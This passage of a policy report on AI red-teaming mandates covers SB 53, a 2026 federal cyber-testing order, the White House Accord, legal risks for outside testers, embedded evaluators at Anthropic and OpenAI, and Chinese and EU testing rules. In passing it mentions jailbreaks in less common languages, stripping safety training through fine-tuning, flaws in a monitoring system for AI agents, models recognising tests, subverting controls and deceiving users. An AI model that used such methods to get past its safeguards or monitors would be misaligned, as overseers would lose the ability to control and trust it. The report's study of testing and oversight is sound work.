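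According to the study, California still has to make basic choices about which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how to sort incident reports. The choice about detail determines how much SB 53 requires on testing. Company B's approach is good enough if officials accept a paragraph on each topic, but not if they expect a description that another team could follow.

Singer and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but want California to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the writers has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, which helps apply the law, and another has joined Anthropic, which must obey it.

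The "verify" half of the approach is much less developed than the "trust" half. SB 53 gives no state office the power to test a model. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. It also quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

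Whistleblowers may be more useful here than that argument implies. The law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, which should include many of a company's red-teamers. An employee who knows that the company cut a promised test short can report it to the attorney general. But this works only if the company made a definite promise in its framework. If it promised "appropriate testing", an employee would have trouble showing that it broke the law.

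The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It concluded that these frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who makes decisions. SB 53 doesn't explicitly require any of the three, since the thresholds it requires don't have to be numerical.

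Supporters of disclosure accept some weakness in exchange for flexibility. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws from the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a strong argument, because a state that prescribed a biology test in 2025 might now be requiring one that all leading models pass or all fail. A disclosure law also avoids giving official approval to a bad test, and it lets outsiders see when one company does much less than its rivals.

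However, the public can compare companies only if they report similar information, and none of the three laws guarantees that they will. If one company reports expert hours and another reports a success rate, the public can tell that both did some testing but can't compare the two. The case for disclosure would therefore be much stronger if the laws required every company to fill in the same reporting fields.

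### A federal hacking test by consent

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave federal agencies until 1 August to build a classified benchmark for advanced cyber capabilities. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the agencies also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order gave a leading role to the director of the National Security Agency, which sent red teams against classified computer systems in the 1980s.

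The order set up a voluntary procedure:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as a covered frontier model.
2. The government can get access to such a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026).
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models* explains that this is meant to promote secure innovation and strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

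The developer decides whether to release a model, even after a bad result. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* quotes a clause stating that the order doesn't authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing" or preclearance system. If a model is very good at hacking into power stations, the government and its partners can use the 30 days to fix weaknesses.

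The White House finished the framework by its deadline. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, reported in early August that talks on the next steps were under way. AI agents had broken into real companies only weeks before, and OpenAI would soon announce that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the company's highest cybersecurity threshold.

This sequence is better than the one in 2023. The government had to build its test before it could ask anyone to take it, and it chose a field in which success is easier to define, because a model either exploits a flaw or doesn't. The 30 days include 20 to 22 weekdays, equal to or slightly more than the 20 business days that the EU's code gives as an example of adequate testing time. But 30 days is the maximum, so the government may get less.

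However, a capability benchmark does not test a model's safeguards. A very capable model with strong safeguards could cross the threshold, while a less capable model that complies with any criminal request stays below it. The score will also depend on whether the government receives a version that does not refuse requests.

Secrecy helps keep the tasks out of training data and away from attackers. But if the tasks and the threshold stay secret, other researchers can't check whether the test is any good, and a state auditor can't use it to judge a developer's framework. The government may end up with a sound method without helping to create a shared one.

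Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports that unanswered questions about the trade-offs of taking part raise doubts about whether the arrangement will work. A developer gives the government early access to a valuable product and might have to delay its launch. In return, it may get better information about the model's dangers, early help for defenders, and some goodwill from officials. Google, Microsoft and others had already agreed in May to give the government access to models for national security purposes, so at least some companies think giving access is worth it.

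Lawyers expect the voluntary test to gain force. Skadden thinks it could become a basis for more substantial federal oversight. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order "voluntary in form" and points to the institutions it creates. Once the government has a benchmark, a threshold and people to run the tests, Congress could make participation compulsory with a fairly short law.

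### The Accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026 Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, another set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

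The table shows how this compares with the other mandates.

| Mandate | When companies have to act | When the method is due |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Commerce requires reports by 28 January 2024 | NIST guidelines by 26 July 2024 |
| EU AI Act | Duty to test from 2 August 2025 | Code of practice by 2 May 2025; published on 10 July |
| Illinois law | Yearly audits from 1 January 2028 | No date |
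| Executive Order 14409 | Never, since testing is voluntary | Classified benchmark by 1 August 2026 |
| Accord | Auditors hired by 31 December 2026 | Standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 |

As in 2023, the Accord's deadline comes before the standards, but the problem is milder. The gap is 31 days instead of 180, and hiring an auditor is only the start of an audit. An auditor who signs a contract in December could spend January learning how the company works and apply the standards in February. The early deadline still does some harm if companies choose auditors, agree fees and set the scope of the work before anyone knows what the standards require. A company might hire a firm that is good at reviewing procedures and then learn that it needs people who can attack a model.

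What the standards cover matters more than the month's delay. Internal controls are a company's rules for its own conduct, such as who approves a release, who can stop one, and who checks that staff ran the tests they reported. Good controls would have helped with a gap in the 2023 pledges, which didn't require anyone to brief senior managers before a release. But a company can have excellent controls and still run a poor test. Unless the standards also cover how to test a model, red-teaming could remain as undefined as before, even if the standards arrive on time.

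CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that policymakers increasingly depend on a new profession of evaluators, who audit AI systems on behalf of the companies that make them. When a mandate requires an auditor but doesn't specify a method, the auditor has to agree on one with the company that is paying for the audit.

### When a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

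The Federal Trade Commission could treat a broken voluntary commitment as a deceptive practice, as Davis Wright Tremaine pointed out about the 2023 pledges. Under the commission's long-standing test, it has to show three things:

1. The company made a claim, left something out or did something that was likely to mislead.
2. Consumers who acted reasonably would have been misled.
3. The point was material, meaning that it was likely to affect their choices.

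The commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone. It would have a strong case against a developer that told customers in January 2027 that an independent auditor had reviewed its safety controls when it hadn't hired one. A developer that advertises "rigorous red-teaming" after asking 50 questions is much safer, because it can point to the broad definitions that the government has used. The lack of an agreed method therefore weakens enforcement by the commission too. The promise to hire an auditor by a fixed date is easier to enforce than the 2023 promise to red-team, because anyone can check whether a company hired one by then.

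A promise to the White House isn't an advertisement, so the Federal Trade Commission would have to show that the promise mattered to customers. This is easier if the company repeats the promise on its website or in a sales contract. The commission generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement of this kind. It usually obtains an order that forbids further deception, and can seek fines if the company breaks the order.

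SB 53 offers a more direct route because California's attorney general can sue a large developer for a materially false statement about catastrophic risk without showing that any consumer relied on it. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. SB 53 can also make a voluntary commitment binding. If a developer includes its Accord audit in the framework it publishes under the law and then skips the audit, it has failed to comply with its own framework, so a careful lawyer might advise leaving the audit out.

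### Bills that would compel testing

Some members of Congress want to make testing mandatory instead of voluntary. The American AI Security Act, a federal bill from September 2026, would do this, and so would the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. Their bill would have the Department of Energy run an evaluation programme for advanced models, forbid developers to deploy a model without taking part, and impose penalties of at least $1 million a day.

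At that rate, a developer would reach SB 53's maximum penalty for a single violation in one day. Under a government programme, companies would also no longer choose their own testers. But requiring tests doesn't ensure that they are good. The department would still have to decide how much effort is enough and which results are tolerable, with a deadline to meet and companies waiting to release their models. The cyber benchmark could give it a starting point for cyber testing. For biological weapons or loss of control, it would have to build on the companies' own methods or on NIST's unfinished guidance.

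A federal law could also displace the state ones. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a weak federal standard could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now. Illinois lets developers comply with its law by following federal rules, but only if those rules require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to its own. The Accord probably wouldn't qualify, because it is voluntary. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares the state bills with the EU's rules, warns that governments still disagree about key definitions and scope, and that such details have often delayed legislation.

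## Who may test: access and legal protection for outside testers

Mandates ranging from the White House pledges to the Accord call for outside testers or auditors, but mostly let the developer choose them and decide what they see. The EU code of practice sets requirements for their skill and access, but the company still appoints them. Outsiders can also test a released model without an invitation, but they risk losing their accounts and, in principle, being sued.

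### What outsiders can see

| Access | What a tester can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Attack the product as an ordinary user would | Why a request failed |
| Model without safeguards | Measure the model's full ability | How well the safeguards work |
| Weights | Study the model's internal calculations, or train it further to remove its refusals | How the company's staff use and monitor the model |
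| Internal records and staff | Check what happened in training and whether staff followed the company's rules | Whatever the company holds back |

When a public chatbot doesn't answer a forbidden question, the user usually can't tell why. A filter may have caught the question, the model may have declined, or the interface may have cut off the reply (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*). Companies can also change a model without notice. If an attack works on 30 of 100 tries in March and 5 of 100 in April, an outsider can't tell whether the company fixed the weakness or replaced the model. Longpre and colleagues say researchers often need a version that stays the same, as well as the version from before safety training.

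The timing of outside testers' access matters as much as its depth. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that outside assessors of its o3 model received both early versions and the final candidates for launch. Giving them both makes sense because early tests leave time to fix problems and late tests cover the model that the company releases.

Even early access before a launch may come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons. First, a model can do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it. Second, much of the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can assess by questioning the model. Third, models increasingly recognise tests. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, adds that tests of a final version could not have caught the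 Hugging Face breach, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it does this kind of work, but it is plainly right about the breach.

*Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture is large enough to survive the loss of one client, but it also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI. A small non-profit that refuses payment has less to lose by publishing unfavorable findings, although it still needs the company to give it access.

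### Testing without an invitation

Much of what the public knows about weaknesses in released models comes from people who tested them without being asked by a company. For example, Longpre and colleagues report that researchers got past safeguards with attacks in less widely spoken languages, and found that customers could remove a model's safety training with the company's own tools for adapting it.

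Such researchers face three separate legal problems in the United States:

- **Contract.** A company's terms of service usually forbid users to seek harmful output, which is exactly what a red team has to do. The company can close the account or sue.
- **Computer misuse.** The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 prohibits access to a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read part of it narrowly, holding that people don't break it merely by using information they are allowed to reach for a forbidden purpose. A jailbreak typed into a valid account is therefore probably not a crime under the Act, but a researcher who opens a new account after a ban is on weaker ground.
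- **Copyright.** The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 forbids people to get around technical measures that control access to a copyrighted work, which can include software.

The Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors since 2022 not to charge good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it covers only the search for a "security flaw or vulnerability". A finding that a model gives worse medical advice to one ethnic group is important but not obviously a security flaw.

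In practice, the most likely penalty is a closed account. Longpre and colleagues report that companies have suspended researchers without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A suspension can also halt a researcher's other projects if they depend on the same model. Some researchers chose less sensitive subjects to avoid penalties, for example by testing text when images or tool use would have revealed more. These observations come from informal discussions among the 23 co-authors and their colleagues, not from a survey, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

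Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies offer a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows the company's policy for disclosing vulnerabilities. They also proposed a technical safe harbour, a promise not to suspend researchers' accounts for doing that research.

The technical promise is harder to keep, because a criminal can also claim to be a researcher. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies let trusted universities or non-profits decide who gets a protected account, or at least offer a transparent appeal to researchers whose accounts they suspend. An appeal is easier for companies to accept, since their automatic defences would still stop everyone at first, but it protects researchers less because they lose access until someone reads the appeal.

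### The copyright exemption that regulators refused

Every three years the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions from the copyright ban and makes recommendations to the Librarian of Congress, who decides. Good-faith security research already had an exemption before the 2024 round. In that round, supporters of AI research asked for another, which would let people get around access controls on generative AI systems to study bias and other harmful output.

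The Copyright Office recommended against the exemption in October 2024, and the Librarian of Congress followed the recommendation. The office accepted that the research was valuable, but concluded that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' terms of service and account suspensions, not from the ban on circumvention. An exemption would therefore have done little to help.

That reasoning is partly persuasive, because a copyright exemption can't reopen a closed account or cancel a contract. But the refusal left researchers without legal certainty about techniques that go beyond typing a prompt, so they again had to rely on the companies for protection.

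The companies have mostly responded by inviting more outside testers, on terms the companies set. In 2025, for example, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would make ChatGPT's agent answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. OpenAI selected the participants, who could attack the product without fear of a ban but had to sign confidentiality agreements that restricted what they could say about their findings.

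The EU code of practice comes closest, among government-backed texts, to the proposed safe harbour. Signatories promise to give some independent evaluators free access to models already on the market, including versions with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate against the evaluators by legal or technical means. In turn, evaluators must avoid disrupting the service, misusing personal data or endangering the public. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

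This covers both parts of what Longpre and colleagues wanted, but only for evaluators whose applications the company accepts under its own published criteria. American lawmakers appear to have done less. California's SB 53, for instance, protects certain employees who report a danger but does not protect outsiders who discover one.

### The government institutes

Government testers have gained access to models through agreements with developers. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their release. Later that year it tested models from both companies jointly with its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute. The arrangement continued after the US administration changed and the American institute was renamed CAISI. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and others agreed to give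 the US government access, and the executive order of that June added the voluntary cyber test.

A government institute doesn't need the developer's money, and its staff can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that no company or non-profit has. But these agreements didn't create a right to access models. Anthropic had worked with the British institute for two years, but Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, reported in September that the company had declined to submit its latest model to the institute.

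Private evaluators had meanwhile begun to test the systems around the models as well as the models themselves. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each shared their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning text. Around the same time, a METR staff member spent three weeks red-teaming part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR reported that the tester found several new vulnerabilities, and Anthropic has since patched some of them. An uninvited researcher could not have found these flaws, because the monitoring system isn't sold and has no public interface.

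### Evaluators inside the companies

After the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on 12 September.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the first such arrangement, with METR, on 15 October. Six METR employees received desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) noted that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's reports. Anthropic's other evaluators see less and have narrower rights to publish.

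Anthropic likened METR's staff to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because bank examiners have legal authority and the bank can't make them leave.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors, each with a defined subject: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some findings as it goes.

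The published terms for the other two assessors are detailed enough to compare with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | First assessment: how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Whether models try to subvert controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Whether OpenAI's tests catch deception and similar behaviour |
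| Time | Just over eleven weeks for the first assessment | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December |
| Redactions | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits | No veto for Anthropic | Needs confirmation before it publishes what staff say | May not publish results on internal-only models |
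| Can explain how redactions affected its conclusions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI's assessors have less freedom inside the company than Altman's promise implied. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". OpenAI had to approve each staff member involved, and it decides whether they get anything beyond the agreed material. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs.

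In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's staff have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet.

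Anthropic had similarly said in September that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. This is true of access, but evaluators have begun to develop standards for reporting. Transluce will document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. A company that wanted stricter terms than its rivals could adopt such a standard now.

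Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but thought the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. He also relayed a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but an assessor that OpenAI might still buy is not independent of it. Mowshowitz also thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work.

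OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord. If others accept this, "auditor" will cover very different jobs. METR had earlier explained, in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it did not claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

### Seeing more and saying less

Two METR reviews from the autumn of 2026 show how access and publication can conflict. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was done under older terms. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether, though it removed nothing.

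METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed two weeks later. This time METR did about fifteen staff interviews and had internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. Anthropic had no veto, but it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help other developers move faster.

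METR had the stronger right to publish in the case where readers got less of the evidence. This makes sense because a reviewer who has seen the training data and the computing budget can reveal many more secrets than one who has seen only a summary, and some of those secrets would help a competitor.

Despite the redactions, METR was able to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR was also allowed to list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. This right is important because without it readers can't tell a thin investigation from a thorough one that the company has redacted.

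Readers of the redacted assessment still can't check its conclusion. Six weeks before it, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside scientists should be able to read an evaluator's evidence and form their own view. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, gave three reasons: companies learn about one another's methods mainly from what is public, scientists outside the industry can't help write standards without evidence, and nobody can tell a good evaluator from a friendly one by reading a verdict. The last reason bears most directly on mandates, because if a law accepts any outside evaluator and the evidence stays secret, a company has a strong incentive to choose a lenient one.

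Apollo's terms at OpenAI also make it difficult to publish what employees say. Suppose an employee tells an assessor that someone switched off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for example from the system's logs. The rule is reasonable because employees can be wrong and a rumour in a safety report could do unjustified damage. If OpenAI declines to confirm the claim, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, but the reader may never learn what the employee said.

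The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and the models behind the summer's breaches caused their damage before they were released. OpenAI could have protected its product plans by delaying publication instead. The unredacted findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can press the company to act, but the public will not see them.

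Assessors who want to be invited back also have a reason to soften their criticism. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the terms, so Transluce may be negotiating for wider access while it writes up its findings from the pilot's narrower access. Transluce has promised to publish which requests OpenAI refused, which should make it harder to quietly trade criticism for access.

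Uninvited testers can choose their own questions and publish the answers, but they will never see a training log, so a mandate that relied only on them would miss what happens inside a company. If it relied only on invited evaluators, the company would decide who asks the questions. Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf and demand the access they need without the company's permission, a power that no American mandate yet matches.

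## Did vague mandates speed up or distort the methods?

A mandate that names no method can still help produce one if it gets companies and governments to fund testing sooner than they otherwise would. It can also push that work towards tests that are easy to show a regulator, or towards the risks named in the text. A mandate could do both, for example by doubling the number of tests while making the average test worse.

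If mandates sped up red-teaming, then staffing, budgets and the number of new methods should have grown faster after the mandates were published than before. Companies should also have finished work just before legal deadlines, a pattern that market demand would not explain because the dates are unrelated to it. Some of the work should have stopped when a mandate ended. Steady growth through all these dates would count against the claim.

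If mandates distorted red-teaming, tests for the risks they named should have multiplied while tests for equally serious risks they left out stalled. Companies should also have come to prefer tests that produce a neat number over tests that find more problems. Evidence that companies neglected the named risks, or worked just as hard on the others, would count against this claim.

### What else was happening in 2023

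Companies were red-teaming AI before the mandates. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, and OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 eleven months before the White House pledges. Majumdar and colleagues recall that when ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI had heard of red-teaming, apart from those with a military or security background. Less than a year later, more than 2,000 people took part in red-teaming at DEF CON. The pledges were made during the same period, so a jump in testing after July 2023 could have come from the pledges, ChatGPT or both.

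Companies also had commercial reasons to test. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) argue that the first company to make its products behave reliably could capture the market, because business customers want chatbots that don't make things up. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for a false claim by its customer service chatbot. OpenAI prominently featured its red-teaming when it announced its video model Sora that year, though no mandate required it to advertise the tests.

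Gillespie and colleagues list financial, reputational and regulatory incentives as the reasons companies set up red teams so quickly. They don't estimate how much each contributed, and their essay draws on general observation rather than a study designed to measure those contributions.

Company tests may also have shaped government texts. The Alignment Research Center checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself before the July pledges listed self-copying as a risk. CSET traces earlier testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks to national security concerns that officials and companies shared. If the White House partly wrote down what the leading companies were already testing, a later match between tests and texts is weak evidence that the texts shaped the tests.

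### Budgets, deadlines and a repeal

A government didn't need a mandate to put serious money into testing. In April 2023, three months before the pledges, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which later became the institute that tests models, although Britain had not required developers to test. Congress set aside up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute for 2024, even though an executive order backed that institute. The two sums aren't strictly comparable, because the British taskforce was also supposed to promote the use of AI.

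Comparing the number of red-teaming papers before and after the October 2023 executive order would tell us little unless we accounted for the growth of the whole field. If red-teaming papers rise from 100 to 200 a year while papers on language models rise from 2,000 to 4,000, red-teaming's share is still 5%. Most of the 104 papers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed date from before the order or the few months after it, so the order can't have prompted much of that work.

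Deadlines provide better evidence that mandates sped something up. NIST published several documents on the last of the 270 days the order allowed. The Future of Life Institute found that five leading developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Neither competition nor a new model explains that timing well. But these deadlines produced documents, and a company can describe its tests more fully without improving them.

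The claim explains less well why evaluators began working inside the companies. OpenAI ties its programme to the White House Accord, but Sam Altman had promised evaluators this access more than two weeks before companies signed the Accord. The breach of Hugging Face more likely prompted his promise, though the Accord may have helped turn it into contracts.

Government work suffered after the repeal of the executive order in January 2025. Commerce never finished its reporting rule, and NIST apparently abandoned its guidance on misuse. There is no public sign, however, that the leading companies tested less. CSET had expected red-teaming to survive a change of policy, partly because developers want reliable products. But the EU's duty to test was due to start that August, so companies selling in Europe also had a legal reason to continue.

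The mandates probably did speed up government guidance and company disclosure. The evidence that they sped up the companies' own testing is much thinner.

### Did companies test what the texts named?

The July pledges and the temporary list in the executive order each named particular risks. Companies' later behaviour often didn't match those lists.

| Risk | In the American texts | What happened |
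|---|---|---|
| Self-copying and use of tools | Both lists | By the end of 2024, four large signatories had shown no public red-teaming for at least one of the two |
| Models trained on biological data | The order set a lower threshold for them | In 2025 CSET found that people often left specialised scientific models out of discussions of red-teaming |
| Chemical weapons | The pledges only | OpenAI tracks chemistry together with biology |
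| AI that improves itself | Neither list | OpenAI tracks it as one of three main areas |
| Dishonesty towards users | Neither list | It helped to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

Companies left some risks on the official lists untested and tested others that the lists omitted, so the lists had limited influence on what companies tested. However, three of the five rows in the table concern OpenAI, and a company that has no tests of its own yet may follow an official list more closely.

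Vague mandates might also have distorted the kind of test companies run. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI red teams look for flaws in single models, mostly in English, and neglect the larger systems and the people who use them. This is true of much of the practice, but vague texts only let companies continue it. The DeepMind and Anthropic exercises of 2022 already concentrated on single models, and the July pledges even included a request that companies consider the effects of connecting a model to other systems.

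Four signatories could point only to the DEF CON event as public evidence of external red-teaming. That event was planned before the pledges, which weakens the suspicion that companies chose tests for show.

### China fixed the questions and the pass mark

China's mandate was much more specific, and a detailed method followed about six months after it took effect. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) explains that the Interim Measures of 2023 require generative AI services that can influence or mobilise the public to pass a security assessment before release. The measures took effect in August 2023, and TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, then set out the method in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). A revised version, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization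 Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect as a national standard on 1 November 2025.

The test of a model's answers has four steps:

1. The provider compiles at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, which range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to infringing copyright. It updates them at least once a month.
2. It puts at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions to the model. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
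3. It asks at least 300 questions that the model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of them.
4. It asks at least 300 questions that the model should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, religion and health. The model may refuse no more than 5% of them.

The 90% pass mark is in the main text of the 2025 standard. The other figures are in an annex of reference methods. In the 2024 text, the question bank sizes were recommendations.

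This method settles points that the White House pledges, the executive order and the EU's Article 55 left open. The provider has to test what the model itself produces, before any further processing, so it can't pass the 90% test by relying on an outside filter. The fourth step also prevents a model from passing by refusing everything.

But with a single pass mark, a model can fail every question on one risk and still pass. The standard sets a minimum of 50 questions on each of 17 risks and 20 on each of the other 14. Suppose a provider writes 2,000 questions, with only 20 on each of those 14 risks. A model could fail all 140 questions on seven of them, answer everything else acceptably, and pass with 93%. Those seven risks could include invasion of privacy and danger to a person's health.

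The pass mark also means little unless everyone uses the same questions. Each provider builds its own question bank, and the 2024 text let providers carry out the assessment themselves. The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values* reports that a laboratory at Fudan University gave ByteDance's chatbot a "safety compliance rate" of 66.4% and OpenAI's GPT-4o 7.1%. ByteDance's result is far below the 90% pass mark, but the laboratory used its own test, so this doesn't show that the chatbot would have failed the official one.

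Companies also couldn't learn exactly what officials wanted from the written figures. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report that the regulator required companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions, which is 10 to 35 times the written minimum. Chinese lawyers who guided companies through the process spoke to ChinaTalk in spring 2024 for *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, and a common theme was that the procedures were "poorly formalized and constantly changing". An employee of one AI company said its tests took months of trial and error, according to The Decoder.

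#### Teaching to the test

Companies could prepare for a fixed test. Stu Woo reported in the Wall Street Journal that specialised agencies now help AI companies pass the 2,000-question test. TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*, which summarises the story, compares them to test-preparation services. The reports don't establish whether such coaching makes a model safer by the government's own measure or only better at the kind of question in the bank.

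The Chinese texts are also the best evidence that naming risks influences which ones people work on. The 2024 version told providers to pay attention to malware, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that deceives people or copies itself. But none of these is among the 31 risks that providers have to test, and the 2025 standard keeps the same 31. *JailBench* (2025), a Chinese set of test prompts, bases its 40 risk categories on the standard. A research team that wants Chinese companies to use its work has good reason to follow the standard.

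*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* reads too much into the numerical thresholds when it treats them as a sign that regulators are willing to impose standards based on capability. The 90% figure measures how often a model produces forbidden content, not what the model could help someone do. A prepared list of questions is closer to a benchmark, although *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) describes the rules as minimum requirements for red-teaming.

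The comparison has limits. The Chinese government licenses these services and decides which political statements are unacceptable, so it can define a failure by decree. An American or European regulator worried about weapons can't, because whether a model gives a novice meaningful help is a question of fact.

### European banks had a method before they had a duty

Unlike the AI red-teaming mandates, the EU's testing rules for financial firms followed an established method. The Bank of England introduced attack exercises for British financial firms in 2014. The EU calls this threat-led testing because each exercise imitates the attackers that a particular firm is likely to face. The European Central Bank published a common framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, made such tests compulsory for the financial firms that supervisors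 select, normally at least once every three years. Legislators told the supervisory authorities to base the detailed rules on TIBER-EU.

In such a test, outside specialists first study who is likely to attack the bank and how. Red-teamers then use that research to attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks, while only a small group at the bank knows about the exercise. Afterwards, the attackers and the bank's defenders review the attack together, and the bank writes a plan to fix the weaknesses. The supervisor confirms that the test followed the rules.

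The test has no pass mark, so a bank whose defences fail still complies if it ran the test properly and plans the repairs. The law specifies the testers' qualifications, the minimum length of the attack and what happens afterwards, but it lets the testers choose the attack.

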